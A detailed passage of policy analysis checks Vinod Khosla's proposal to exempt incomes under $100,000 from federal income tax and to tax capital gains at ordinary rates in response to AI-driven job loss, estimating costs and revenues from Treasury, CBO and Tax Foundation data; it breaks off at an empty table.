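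Free labor alone would not cut the price of goods that cost $100,000 today to $10,000. Workers receive about half of all income from production, including the pay of people who make parts, materials and machines. If that pay vanished and companies passed on all the savings, the goods would still cost about $50,000. To reach $10,000, the other half, which consists of profits, rents, depreciation and taxes on production, would have to shrink by 80%. Some of it would shrink, because robots could build cheaper machines. But land would not become more plentiful, and Khosla's hopes for cheap energy depend on fusion power, which is not yet commercially available.

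The forecast of lower prices also conflicts with the forecast that income will shift to owners of capital, because the same savings can't fully produce both. If competition passes all the savings on to customers, profits don't grow, and owners have no windfall for the government to tax. If companies keep the savings as profit, owners get richer, but prices stay high. The savings could also be split, with prices falling less and profits growing less.

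Citrini Research, a financial newsletter, drew the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions in a widely read scenario for 2028. It imagined unemployment of 10.2% and a downward spiral in which people without wages stop spending, because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods." Lichtenberg reports that Citadel Securities rejected the scenario, arguing that past jumps in productivity raised output and real incomes. In his essay, Khosla expects people to consume more as prices fall, but only if the government gives them an income, for example through a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). In July 2026 he repeated that abundance will come "only if the politics permits", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

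### How much federal revenue depends on wages?

About two-thirds of federal revenue comes from taxes on work. In the 2025 fiscal year, the individual income tax supplied about half of federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third and the corporate income tax less than a tenth, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Payroll taxes fall entirely on work. Wages make up about two-thirds of the income people report on their tax returns, so if they account for a proportionate share of the income tax, they supply another third of federal revenue. This estimate is rough because wages and investment income are taxed at different rates.

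Income that moves from workers to shareholders is still taxed, though, and the government could collect more or less than before. Suppose an employer spends $100 more on pay for an unmarried worker who earns $80,000. After the employer's payroll tax, the worker's wages rise by about $93. The government collects about $14 in payroll tax from the employer and worker and about $20 in income tax at the worker's 22% rate, for a total of about $35. For a worker in the 12% bracket, the total is about $25.

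If the company replaces the worker and keeps the $100 as profit, it owes 21% in corporate income tax, or $21. What happens to the remaining $79 decides the result:

| What happens to the $100 | Federal tax |
|---|---|
| Pay for a worker in the 12% band | About $25 |
| Pay for a worker in the 22% band | About $35 |
| Profit that the company keeps, with shareholders holding their shares until death | $21 |
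| Profit that the company pays at once to shareholders in the top bracket | About $40 |

The revenue problem Khosla describes therefore arises when companies keep their profits and shareholders don't sell their shares. It shrinks or disappears when profits quickly reach wealthy people who pay tax on them. Companies can also delay the $21 in corporate tax, because the 2025 tax law lets them deduct the full cost of equipment such as AI chips in the year they buy it.

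One percentage point of gross domestic income is about $330 billion a year. If that much moved from workers in the 22% tax bracket to profits that companies keep, the government would lose roughly $45 billion a year, out of total revenue of about $5.2 trillion. If it moved from workers in the 12% bracket, the loss would be nearer $14 billion. A drop of one or two points in labor's share of income would therefore strain the budget only slightly, but the drop of 20 or 30 points that Khosla's forecast implies could cost the government hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

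A shift from wages to profit would affect Social Security and Medicare sooner, because they rely heavily on payroll taxes. When $100 moves from wages to profit, the programs lose about $14 in payroll tax. Higher taxes on shareholders don't replace that money unless Congress transfers it to them.

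## How many people would stop paying, and what would that cost?

Exempting everyone who earns less than $100,000 would remove the income tax from about 75 million tax returns, not 125 million, because the other filers under that limit already owe nothing. The government would lose roughly $300 billion to $400 billion a year if people earning more got no exemption, and about twice that or more if everyone's first $100,000 became exempt.

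### Where the 125 million comes from

Khosla's headcount matches a table in the federal government's annual financial report. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Burden* (2026) sorts returns for 2022, the latest year it covers, by adjusted gross income (AGI):

| AGI in 2022 | Returns (millions) | Income tax ($ billions) | Average tax per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $15,000 | 29.8 | 0.4 | $13 |
| $15,000 to $30,000 | 25.1 | 11.9 | $475 |
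| $30,000 to $50,000 | 29.0 | 51.6 | $1,779 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 39.0 | 213.2 | $5,468 |
| **All under $100,000** | **123.0** | **277.1** | **$2,254** |
| $100,000 or more | 38.4 | 1,862.8 | $48,531 |

The 123.0 million returns under $100,000 match the "123 million people" Khosla mentioned in March. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Burden* table for 2021 lists 124.6 million, which rounds to his 125 million. He hasn't named a source, but both numbers probably come from these tables.

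The Treasury's column label, "Taxable Returns", is misleading, because the total of 161.3 million is about the number of all returns filed, including those on which no tax is due. According to *Who Doesn't Pay Taxes*, an analysis of IRS data by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, 31.4% of filers owed no income tax for 2022, or about 51 million returns. For 2023 it was 30.5%, or 49 million of 160.6 million returns.

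If all 51 million of those returns were under $100,000, an exemption would help the filers of the other 72 million returns under $100,000. But some were probably above $100,000, since people with high incomes can have large deductions or business losses. *Who Pays Income Taxes?* (Brady, 2026) reports that 70% of the returns with no tax in 2023 had incomes up to $50,000. If the same was true in 2022, and every other return with no tax was above $100,000, the exemption would help the filers of 87 million returns. The answer is probably much closer to 72 million, because most people with six-figure incomes pay income tax. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, estimates that only about 7% of the top tenth of households owe nothing.

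About a third of all tax returns are joint, so more people than returns would be affected. If a third of the roughly 75 million returns that would benefit were joint, about 100 million adults would stop paying, fewer than the 125 million in Khosla's proposal. The real number is probably below 100 million, because couples tend to have higher combined incomes and are more likely to exceed $100,000.

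Single parents would be the least likely to gain, because many already owe no income tax. The National Taxpayers Union found that 61% of head-of-household returns owed none in 2023, compared with 30% of single people's returns and 20% of joint ones. People with no taxable income would also gain nothing. The largest benefits would go to the higher earners in the exempt group. Returns with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000 made up less than a third of those under the limit in 2022 but accounted for 77% of that group's tax.

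Some parents who owe nothing could still gain, depending on how Congress wrote the exemption. For example, the single parent of two who earns $60,000 now gets a $452 refund because child tax credits exceed the tax. If the exemption only canceled tax still owed after credits, this parent would gain nothing. If it worked as a larger deduction, the credits would have no tax to cancel, and the government would pay out the refundable part in cash, up to $3,400. The parent would be $2,948 better off, and the exemption would cost more than the tax tables suggest.

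### Why another source says 40% pay nothing

The Tax Policy Center's *Who Will Pay No Federal Individual Income Tax in 2025?* estimates that 40% of households, or about 76 million, owe no income tax. That is well above the IRS's figure of 30.5% of returns, mainly because the Tax Policy Center also counts households that don't file. Its figures imply about 190 million households, roughly 30 million more than the number of returns. Most people who don't file have too little income to be required to, so adding these 30 million households to the IRS's 49 million returns with no tax gives 79 million, close to the Tax Policy Center's 76 million.

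Subtracting 76 million from Khosla's 123 million would therefore be wrong, because the 123 million includes only people who filed, and about 30 million of the 76 million households did not.

Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports a similar-sounding but different statistic, that the bottom 40% of taxpayers pay effectively no income tax on average after refundable credits. Because this is an average, some people in the group pay tax while others receive more in credits than they owe.

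### The cost of an abrupt exemption

If the exemption had applied in 2022 and nobody had changed their behavior, it would have cost $277 billion, the amount of income tax paid by people with incomes under $100,000. That was 13% of all income tax. The cost in 2023 would have been similar. The bottom three-quarters of returns, those with AGI below $105,604, accounted for $294 billion, or 13.7% of the tax, according to York and Kraschel's data.

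The cost today is probably higher, because income tax revenue has grown. It was $2,656 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Receipts by Source*. If people with incomes under $100,000 paid 13% of that, exempting them would cost $345 billion. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, puts their share at about 15% (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*), which would bring the cost to about $400 billion. But the cost could be closer to $300 billion if most of the recent growth in revenue came from people with high incomes.

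If Khosla is right that his capital gains change would raise about $400 billion a year, it would cover an abrupt exemption.

Fortune's first estimate of the cost was much higher. Gioino wrote that households with incomes under $100,000 probably pay "at most $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion" in income tax. She started from total income tax revenue of $2.6 trillion, so her range would mean that these households pay 38% to 54% of it. She also wrote that the IRS does not report separate figures by income, but the Treasury's table contains them.

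The estimate also implies tax rates well above current ones. People with incomes under $100,000 reported about $4.5 trillion of income in 2022, so $1 trillion of tax would be 22% of it, and $1.4 trillion would be 31%. A single worker with $100,000 in wages, at the top of the group, pays about 13% today. Gioino wrote "at most", so her estimate isn't strictly false, but it is three to five times the tax these households paid in 2022. Eight days after her estimate appeared, Fortune published Angelo's article with the 15% figure.

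If the exemption also covered payroll tax, the cost would be much higher. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington group that campaigns for smaller deficits, studied a similar idea from the Trump administration with a $150,000 limit. Its *Ending Taxes Below $150,000 Would Lose $10 to $15 Trillion* estimates that this would cost about $10 trillion through 2035 for income tax alone, and about $15 trillion if the government also refunded workers' half of the payroll tax.

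Khosla wants the exemption to start in 2030. If the limit stayed at $100,000, inflation would push more people above it each year. At 3% inflation, $100,000 in 2030 would buy what about $89,000 buys in 2026. The Treasury's tables already show this shift, with 1.6 million fewer returns under $100,000 in 2022 than in 2021 and 2.6 million more above it. Raising the limit with inflation would keep inflation from pushing people above it, but would cost more.

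### The $75 billion refund

Khosla's June estimate that 75 million people under $75,000 pay about $75 billion in income tax is only about half of what they pay.

In 2022, people with incomes under $50,000 paid $64 billion in income tax. By late May 2024, the IRS had received about 21 million returns for 2023 from people with incomes between $50,000 and $75,000, according to Financial Planning's *How many millionaires?*. The Treasury's averages for neighboring income groups suggest a typical tax of about $4,000 per return, which would add $83 billion. That brings the total to nearly $150 billion, not counting people who filed later in the year.

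Khosla's figures are much closer to the totals for the bottom half of taxpayers. In 2023, that half filed 76.5 million returns and paid $69.9 billion, but it included only people with adjusted gross income below $53,801. He may have combined this group's number of people and amount of tax with a higher income limit.

The mistake affects the rest of the June plan, because a refund costing $150 billion a year would leave only $250 billion for displaced workers, instead of $325 billion. Khosla could keep the cost near $75 billion by lowering the limit to about $54,000, but then the single worker earning $60,000 would get nothing back.

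### The jump at $100,000

An exemption that stops abruptly is relatively cheap because it gives nothing to anyone above the limit. The drawback is the sudden tax bill just above the limit. For a single worker who earns $100,001 in 2026, it is made up as follows:

| Part of the $100,001 | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| $16,100 standard deduction | 0% | $0 |
| Next $12,400 | 10% | $1,240 |
| Next $38,000 | 12% | $4,560 |
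| Remaining $33,501 | 22% | $7,370 |
| **Total** | | **$13,170** |

A single worker earning more than $100,000 would need to earn about $118,700 to take home as much, after income tax and the employee's half of payroll tax, as someone earning exactly $100,000. Anyone earning between those amounts would take home more if their pay were cut to $100,000. For a married couple with a joint limit of $100,000, the jump in income tax at the limit would be smaller, at about $7,640, because couples get a larger deduction and wider tax brackets.

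Many people just above the limit could get under it without a pay cut. If the limit applied to AGI, a single worker earning $105,000 could put $5,000 into a traditional workplace retirement account, which reduces AGI. That would save $14,270 in income tax, nearly three times the contribution. Others could ask their employer to delay a bonus until January. The estimate of $300 billion to $400 billion leaves out the revenue lost this way because it is static, meaning it assumes people don't change their behavior.

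The government could instead phase out the benefit gradually. If the $13,170 that a single worker saves at $100,000 shrank to zero between $100,000 and $150,000, the worker would lose about 26 cents of it for each extra dollar earned, on top of the usual 22 or 24 cents of income tax. The combined rate would be 48% to 50%, well above the top income tax rate of 37%.

A phase-out also costs more than a sharp cutoff, because people above the limit receive part of the benefit. CRFB's $10 trillion estimate is for an exemption that phases out between $150,000 and $200,000. Households with incomes under $150,000 pay about a quarter of gross income taxes, roughly twice the share paid by those under $100,000. An exemption with a similar phase-out starting at $100,000 might therefore cost about half as much, or very roughly $500 billion a year on average through 2035.

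### If everyone's first $100,000 were exempt

Exempting the first $100,000 of everyone's income would avoid the jump without creating unusually high rates. The simplest way would be to raise the standard deduction to $100,000. But people with high incomes would then benefit too, and they would save the most because a deduction removes income from their highest tax bracket. A single person in the 37% bracket would save $31,043 a year, more than twice as much as a single worker earning $100,000.

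A rough estimate of the cost can treat every return above $100,000 as a married couple with the average income for its group. Raising a couple's standard deduction from $32,200 to $100,000 would save them the following amounts at 2026 rates:

| AGI | Returns in 2022 (millions) | Saving for a couple with the group's average income | Total cost ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 25.9 | $8,600 | 223 |
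| $200,000 to $500,000 | 10.0 | $15,800 | 158 |
| $500,000 or more | 2.5 | $25,100 | 62 |

These savings total about $443 billion. Adding the $277 billion saved by people with incomes under $100,000 gives $720 billion a year, 2.6 times the cost of the abrupt exemption. Single people would save more than the table assumes, and people who itemize or have large capital gains would save less. The cost would be much higher if each spouse could exempt $100,000, because a couple would then pay nothing on their first $200,000.

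Khosla's estimate of $400 billion from capital gains would cover little more than half of the $720 billion.

### Two Senate bills with cost estimates

Nobody appears to have published a full cost estimate for Khosla's exemption, but independent groups have estimated the cost of two similar plans that Democratic senators introduced in March 2026. Cory Booker's Keep Your Pay Act would more than double the standard deduction for everyone. Chris Van Hollen's Working Americans' Tax Cut Act would limit its tax cut to people with low and middle incomes.

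Under Van Hollen's bill, a single person with AGI up to $80,500 would pay either their ordinary tax or 25.5% of their AGI above $46,000, whichever is lower. Those with AGI below $46,000 would therefore owe nothing. Both thresholds are twice as high for couples.

Booker's larger deduction would cost $5.1 trillion over ten years and Van Hollen's alternative tax would cost $1.4 trillion, Novak estimates in *Deductions vs. Rate Caps*, an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Watson and York give higher Tax Foundation estimates, $5.9 trillion and $1.6 trillion, in *Details and Analysis of the Van Hollen and Booker Tax Cut Plans*. Both groups find that Booker's deduction would cost nearly four times as much, even though Van Hollen's bill would let people earn more before they owe any tax.

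| | Booker's standard deduction | Van Hollen's alternative tax |
|---|---|---|
| Single person owes nothing up to | $37,500 | $46,000 |
| Head of household owes nothing up to | $56,250 | $64,400 |
| Married couple owes nothing up to | $75,000 | $92,000 |
| Income limit for any benefit | None | $80,500 single; $161,000 couple |
| Cost in 2027, the first full year | $431 billion | $125 billion |
| Average gain, poorest fifth of households | $0 | $0 |
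| Average gain, middle fifth | $2,065 | $1,505 |
| Average gain, 80th to 90th percentile | $7,165 | $0 |
| Average gain, richest 0.1% | $6,265 | $0 |

The annual costs and average gains in the table are Novak's and cover only the larger deduction and the alternative tax, not the bills' other measures. Booker's bill would also expand tax credits for children and low-paid workers, and Novak estimates in *The Keep Your Pay Act* that this raises the ten-year cost to $6.4 trillion. With the credits, the poorest fifth of households would gain an average of $1,840, compared with nothing from the deduction alone. Khosla has not proposed larger credits to go with his exemption.

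Booker has also suggested raising the top two income tax rates to 41% and 43%. Novak estimates that this would bring in $1.4 trillion and leave a shortfall of about $5.0 trillion. Booker has mentioned higher business taxes as well, but without enough detail to estimate the revenue. Van Hollen's bill would nearly pay for itself with a surtax of 5% to 12% on incomes above $1 million, or $1.5 million for couples. Watson and York estimate that the surtax would raise nearly $1.5 trillion, leaving a shortfall of only $86 billion over ten years.

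Van Hollen's bill costs less than Khosla's abrupt exemption mainly because it sets a lower limit for single people than for couples. A couple could earn up to $92,000 without owing tax, almost as much as under Khosla's plan, but a single person could earn only $46,000. Khosla's plan would also cost much less if its $100,000 limit applied to couples and the limit for single people were half that.

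The bill would also nearly eliminate the jump in tax at its income limit. A single worker earning $46,000 would save the most, $3,340. Above that income, the 25.5% rate would gradually shrink the saving. At the $80,500 limit, the worker would owe $8,798 under the alternative and $8,880 under the ordinary rules. Earning one more dollar would raise the worker's tax by about $80, compared with $13,170 under a version of Khosla's plan with an abrupt cutoff.

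Some workers would keep less of each raise. A single worker earning $60,000 would save $1,450 a year but pay 25.5% on each extra dollar, up from 12% today.

The same method would work less well with a $100,000 exemption for single people. The alternative tax would have to recover $13,170 instead of $3,340, and the ordinary rate at that income is already 22% to 24%. At 25.5%, the alternative tax would gain on the ordinary tax so slowly that people earning several hundred thousand dollars would still benefit. Ending the benefit by an income of about $150,000 would require a rate of about 50%.

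## How much would taxing capital gains like wages raise?

Taxing long-term capital gains like wages would probably raise between $20 billion and $160 billion a year, far less than the $400 billion Khosla estimates. If investors kept selling as much as they do now, the government would collect about $236 billion more. But many would sell less to avoid the higher tax, and economists disagree about how much less.

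### If nobody changed their behavior

Khosla put the revenue at about $400 billion a year in his June Financial Times article but did not explain the figure. The simplest check is a static estimate, which needs only the amount of gains and the change in the tax rate.

The Congressional Research Service assumed that Americans would realize $1.387 trillion of long-term gains in 2025, based on a projection by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Raising the tax rate on those gains by five percentage points would bring in $69.4 billion. Khosla's plan would raise the top rate by 17 points, from 20% to 37%, and 17% of $1.387 trillion is $236 billion.

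The size of the increase would depend on the investor's income. For a single person with $80,000 of taxable income, the rate on an extra dollar of gains would rise from 15% to 22%. For someone with $400,000, it would rise from 15% to 35%. Most gains go to people in the top brackets, so 17 points is a reasonable average.

Taxing dividends like wages too would add a little. The Center for American Progress' *Capital Gains* (2020) cites an estimate of $224 billion in qualifying dividends for 2019. Raising the tax rate on that amount by 17 percentage points would add $38 billion, bringing the static total to about $274 billion.

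To raise $400 billion from gains alone, the government would need a top rate of about 49%, even if nobody sold less. Alternatively, realized gains would have to be about $2.35 trillion a year, 70% more than the projection for 2025. Gains may already be somewhat higher than projected. CBO raised its forecast in February 2026 because asset values had gone up, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

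### Why investors would sell less

Most employees have little control over when they are paid, but investors can put off the tax on a gain by not selling, or avoid it entirely by keeping the asset until they die.

Suppose a top-bracket investor owns $100,000 of shares that cost almost nothing and is considering selling them to buy a better investment. Selling today costs $23,800 in tax and leaves $76,200 to reinvest. If the investor plans to leave the money to heirs, the new investment has to grow about 1.4% a year faster than the old shares to catch up within 20 years. At ordinary rates the tax would be $40,800, and the new investment would have to grow about 2.7% a year faster. Fewer investments would do that, so the investor would be more likely to keep the shares.

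### How the standard model works

Economists measure this response with the realization elasticity, the percentage by which realized gains fall when the tax rate rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising the rate by a tenth, say from 20% to 22%, reduces realized gains by about 5%. A small tax increase raises money if the elasticity is below 1 and loses money if it is above 1.

The model that government estimators commonly use is:

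G = A · exp(−bt)

Here G is the amount of gains people realize in a year, t is the tax rate, and A is the amount they would realize if there were no tax. Each additional percentage point of tax reduces realized gains by about b percent.

Revenue is tG, the tax rate times the gains investors realize. The elasticity of those gains is bt, so investors respond more strongly as the rate rises. Revenue peaks at t = 1/b, where the elasticity reaches 1. Above that rate, further increases lose more revenue through reduced sales than they bring in.

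The revenue raised depends on how strongly investors respond to the tax rate. The Congressional Research Service considers an elasticity of 0.34 an upper limit on the long-run response. The Joint Committee on Taxation, the congressional office that makes official revenue estimates, uses about 0.68. Both elasticities are measured at a 22% tax rate, so dividing each by 0.22 gives b.

The calculation below starts from a tax rate of 21.2%, CBO's estimate of the average rate on an additional dollar of long-term gains, including the 3.8% net investment income tax. Adding 17 points brings the rate to 38.2%.

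| | Elasticity of 0.34 | Elasticity of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of b | 1.545 | 3.1 |
| Rate that raises the most revenue | 65% | 32% |
| Fall in realized gains | 23% | 41% |
| Gains still realized | $1,067 billion | $819 billion |
| Revenue at 38.2% | $407 billion | $313 billion |
| Revenue at 21.2% | $294 billion | $294 billion |
| **Extra revenue per year** | **$113 billion** | **$19 billion** |

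The results change little if the starting rate is 20%, which the Congressional Research Service uses for its own estimates. The extra revenue is then $117 billion or $26 billion.

With the lower elasticity, total revenue from long-term gains would be $407 billion, close to Khosla's estimate. He may have counted all the tax investors would pay after the change, including the $294 billion they already pay. He hasn't published a calculation, so this is a guess.

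Under either assumption, no tax rate would raise an extra $400 billion from this amount of gains. With an elasticity of 0.34, revenue peaks at a rate of 65%, which would bring in about $164 billion more than today. With an elasticity of 0.68, it peaks at 32%, which would bring in about $24 billion more.

The summary of the Congressional Research Service report appears to swap two revenue estimates for a five-point increase. It lists about $55 billion with an elasticity of 0.34 and $44 billion with an elasticity of 0.19, but a higher elasticity means a stronger response, which must leave less revenue. The main table gives $43.6 billion for 0.34 and $54.7 billion for 0.19, and the formula produces the same results.

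### An estimate of nearly the same policy

The Tax Foundation's *Tax Capital Gains and Dividends at Ordinary Income Tax Rates* estimates that this change would raise $137 billion over the ten years from 2027 to 2036. That averages less than $14 billion a year, about 3% of what Khosla expects. Accounting for a slightly smaller economy lowers the estimate to $75 billion.

The Tax Foundation projects that revenue would fall in the first few years, because investors would put off selling, and rise later in the decade.

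A smaller tax increase would raise more than full ordinary rates would. York and Watson's *Raise the Top Tax Rate on Capital Gains and Dividends to 30 Percent* estimates that a top rate of 30% would raise $362.5 billion over the same ten years, more than two and a half times as much. This fits a model in which revenue peaks at a tax rate of about 32%.

The first few points of a capital gains tax increase raise the most money. The Congressional Budget Office's (2024) budget options include a two-point increase on long-term gains and dividends. It would raise $110 billion from 2026 to 2035, or $55 billion per point, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Revenue Savings Options*. York and Watson's ten-point increase would raise about $36 billion per point, and the 17-point increase only about $8 billion per point.

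The Tax Foundation's estimate for gains alone may be negative. Shareholders can't delay dividends as they can delay a sale, so higher rates on dividends should raise money fairly reliably. If dividends stayed at their 2019 level, raising the tax rate on them by 17 percentage points would bring in up to $380 billion over ten years, more than the Tax Foundation's $137 billion estimate for gains and dividends together. But companies might respond by paying smaller dividends.

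An official estimate could also show Khosla's plan raising almost nothing or losing money. President Biden proposed a 39.6% rate on gains for people with incomes above $1 million. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Joint Committee on Taxation would probably have estimated that this rate alone would lose money. But Biden also proposed taxing gains at death, which would have given people less reason to delay selling.

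### The 1986 rush to sell

Much of the disagreement about elasticities exists because it is hard to separate a change in when people sell from a change in how much they sell over the long run. The clearest example is the 1986 tax reform, which raised the top rate on gains from 20% to 28% starting in 1987. Investors knew the increase was coming and hurried to sell before it took effect.

| Year | Realized gains |
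|---|---|
| 1985 | $170.6 billion |
| 1986 | $324.4 billion |
| 1987 | $144.2 billion |

Much of the rush came in December 1986, when investors realized seven times as much in capital gains as in December 1985, according to a study that the Congressional Research Service cites.

Gains fell by 56% between 1986 and 1987, when the tax rate rose by eight points. That implies an elasticity of about 2.2 at a 22% rate, which makes investors seem extremely sensitive to tax. Comparing 1985 with 1987 leaves out the rush to sell before the increase and gives an elasticity of about 0.5. Share prices and the economy also changed, so neither comparison gives a good estimate, but the first would wrongly suggest that the tax increase lost a lot of revenue.

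Investors would probably rush to sell before Khosla's plan took effect too, because it would start after 2028 and they would have plenty of warning. Someone in the top bracket with a $1 million gain would save $170,000 by selling before the change. If realized gains rose by 90%, as they did in 1986, the government would collect roughly $265 billion extra that year. Some of that money would come from sales that would otherwise have been taxed later at the higher rate.

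The Congressional Research Service doubts that a tax increase without advance notice would cause a large temporary drop in sales. A tax cut can prompt people to sell appreciated assets they have been holding, but after a surprise increase they continue to hold them. The revenue losses the Tax Foundation projects for the early years may therefore be too large for a surprise increase, though they are more plausible if investors have time to sell first.

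### What studies of investors have found

In 1990, when Congress was debating a cut in the capital gains tax, the Joint Committee used an elasticity of 0.76, which is similar to the current official one. The Treasury used 0.98 and has since lowered its figure to 0.72. Studies available in 1990 offered little guidance because their elasticities ranged from about 0.3 to 3.8.

Many of the highest early estimates came from comparing people with different tax rates in the same year. This method doesn't separate changes in when people sell from lasting changes in how much they sell. For example, a business owner whose income drops for a year may sell shares then because their tax rate is temporarily lower. The sale would look like a strong response to low taxes, even if the owner would not sell more under a permanently lower rate.

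In 1994, Leonard Burman and William Randolph tried to avoid this problem by comparing people in states with different tax rates, since those differences usually last. They found an elasticity of 0.22 for lasting tax differences and more than 6 for temporary ones. The 0.22 estimate was not statistically significant, so people may not respond to lasting differences.

Ole Agersnap and Owen Zidar studied changes in state taxes from 1980 to 2016. They accounted for people who moved to another state to avoid a tax increase, because moving within the country does not avoid a federal tax. Investors responded strongly at first, then less over time. The Congressional Research Service derives an elasticity of 0.31 from their results for the ninth and tenth years after a tax change. But estimates for those years are imprecise, since much else can affect a state's investors over a decade.

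In a 2024 study that followed individual taxpayers, Tim Dowd and Robert McClelland estimated an elasticity of 0.71, close to the official one, when they included tax rates from up to four years earlier. The Congressional Research Service says their method is similar to that of a 2015 study, which it suspects of mixing changes in when people sell assets with their lasting response to tax rates.

The table below applies a range of elasticities to the 17-point increase, starting from a rate of 21.2% and $1.387 trillion of gains.

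| Elasticity at a 22% rate | Where it comes from | Rate that raises the most | Extra revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody changes behavior | No peak | $236 billion |
| 0.19 | Congressional Research Service, lower estimate | Above 100% | $163 billion |
| 0.34 | Congressional Research Service, upper limit | 65% | $113 billion |
| 0.50 | Matthew Eichner and Todd Sinai, national data over many years | 44% | $66 billion |
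| 0.68 | Joint Committee on Taxation | 32% | $19 billion |
| 0.79 | Gerald Auten and David Joulfaian, individual tax records | 28% | −$7 billion |

The Congressional Research Service lists twelve statistical estimates published since 1990, with a median of about 0.5. At that median, Khosla's change would raise about $66 billion a year, or roughly a fifth of the cost of an abrupt exemption. The median is only a rough guide because some studies separate out timing much better than others.

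These studies also provide little direct evidence about a 17-point increase, because most rely on much smaller differences in tax rates. The top federal rate on gains reached 49% for some people in the 1970s, but the stock market also did badly then, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in gains was due to tax.

### A limit on how much people can sell

The Congressional Research Service's *Boundaries on the Long-Run Realization Response to Changes in Capital Gains Taxes* (2025) tests the elasticities against the fact that, in the long run, people can't realize more gains than their assets have produced. If they already realize most of their gains, even abolishing the tax couldn't increase sales much.

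The analysis compares the growth in people's assets from 1987 to 2023 with the gains on their tax returns. It leaves out homes, pensions and other assets whose gains mostly escape the tax. After adjusting for unreported gains, it finds that investors realized about 61% of the growth. So if there were no taxes or selling costs, and investors sold every asset each year, realized gains would rise by only about 63%.

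An increase of that size implies an elasticity of 0.34. But even without a tax, many people would keep some assets, such as a family business or a controlling stake in a company. If investors would realize 80% of their gains rather than all of them, the elasticity falls to 0.19.

Some of the larger statistical estimates fail this test badly. By the Congressional Research Service's calculation, one 2015 study of taxpayers implies that realized gains would more than quadruple if all taxes and selling costs disappeared. Investors don't accrue nearly enough new gains each year to sustain that.

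The limit is less conclusive for a tax increase than for a tax cut, because sales can't rise above the total growth in assets but can fall a long way when taxes go up. The 0.34 figure applies to Khosla's plan only if investors respond to tax increases along the same curve as to tax cuts. The analysis is strong evidence against very high elasticities, but it doesn't prove that a 38% rate would raise $113 billion.

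### Are official estimates too low?

Sarin, Summers and colleagues argue in *Rethinking How We Score Capital Gains Tax Reform* (2021) that taxing capital gains at ordinary rates could raise hundreds of billions of dollars more over a decade than leading estimates suggest. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at $1 trillion. Adding that to the Tax Foundation's estimate would give about $114 billion a year, almost the same as the model's result with an elasticity of 0.34. Even that total would be more than $280 billion a year below Khosla's figure.

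Their main argument is that investors who delay a sale often pay the tax later, on a larger gain. Suppose an investor has $100 in an asset that grows by 10% a year. At a 20% tax rate, the investor sells every year and pays $4.16 over two years. At 40%, the investor waits until the end of the second year to sell, and pays $8.40 on a gain of $21. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that the higher rate had eliminated all the revenue, although it about doubled revenue over the two years.

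Sarin and colleagues found some evidence that investors delay selling in this way. In 2016, Californians held their assets for about a year longer than people in low-tax states. Investors nationwide held assets for only about three years on average, so a higher tax is less likely to make most of them wait until death. But that average covers only assets people sold, so it leaves out the founders and heirs who never sell.

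The Congressional Research Service also favors a low elasticity, but it disagrees about what happens to unsold gains. It cites evidence that, in the long run, owners hold almost all of them until death. If that is right, the government would never collect much of the tax that investors put off, and the two-year example would be too optimistic.

Sarin and colleagues also argue that many investors can't choose when to realize their gains. A person who invests through a mutual fund or a private equity partnership owes tax when the fund's managers sell. Nearly half of gains now come through mutual funds and pass-through businesses, whose owners pay the tax on the business's profits. The share of long-term gains that came from selling corporate stock fell from 41% in 1997 to 27% in 2012.

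A large tax increase could raise much more if some gains respond less to the tax rate than others. Suppose half of all gains don't respond at all and the other half have an elasticity of 1.36, so the average is still 0.68. As the rate rises, the responsive half shrinks and the unresponsive half makes up more of what remains. The 17-point increase would then raise about $63 billion a year, compared with $19 billion if all gains responded equally.

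But fund managers might also respond to a tax increase, especially if their clients want to avoid the tax. Sarin and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study found that gains from pass-through businesses were more sensitive to tax rates than other gains. That study's data ended in 2008, so it may not describe today's funds.

They also test the official elasticity against research on how taxes affect people's wealth, which implies that doubling the tax rate from 20% to 40% would reduce realized gains by only about 11%. But this calculation provides little support for a low elasticity, because it assumes that investors don't change when they sell, and that is the main behavior in dispute.

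Equal rates could also raise money outside the capital gains tax. Some managers of private investment funds, including venture capitalists, receive much of their pay as a share of the fund's profits, known as carried interest, which makes up about 10% of all capital gains. If gains were no longer taxed at a lower rate than wages, these managers and other well-paid people would have less reason to turn their pay into gains.

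### Do people with incomes above $10 million get 40% of gains?

Khosla's claim that people with incomes above $10 million account for about 40% of capital gains is plausible, but the available figures don't confirm it. Sarin and colleagues report that, in a 2019 survey, the wealthiest 1% of households realized about two-thirds of all gains. If Khosla is right, people with incomes above $10 million, a much smaller group, would receive about 60% as much as that 1%. The comparison is imperfect because the 1% is defined by wealth, not income.

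The 40% can't be exactly this group's share of both capital gains and capital gains taxes. Fortune reported it in March as the share of taxes. If the group received 40% of gains and paid the top rate of 23.8%, while the average rate was about 21%, it would pay about 45% of the tax. At those rates, a group that paid 40% of the tax would receive about 36% of gains.

If the claim about gains is correct, $555 billion of the $1.387 trillion belongs to people with incomes above $10 million. Raising the tax rate on those gains by 17 percentage points would bring in $94 billion if no one changed their behavior. The revenue would depend heavily on what a small number of people decided to sell.

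Many people with incomes above $10 million probably don't make that much every year. A founder who sells a company for $20 million may do so only once. People who make large, occasional sales have a strong reason to plan around a tax increase. But Alan Auerbach and Jonathan Siegel found almost no lasting response among very wealthy investors after separating out changes in the timing of sales.

### How much does revenue change from year to year?

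Revenue from capital gains rises and falls sharply with asset prices. Realized gains reached 8.7% of the economy in 2021, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2023), which expected them to fall to 3.7% by 2033. Applying those shares to today's economy of about $33 trillion shows how much the revenue from Khosla's change could vary:

| Realized gains as a share of the economy | Amount of gains | Extra revenue with no response | With an elasticity of 0.34 | With an elasticity of 0.68 |
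|---|---|---|---|---|
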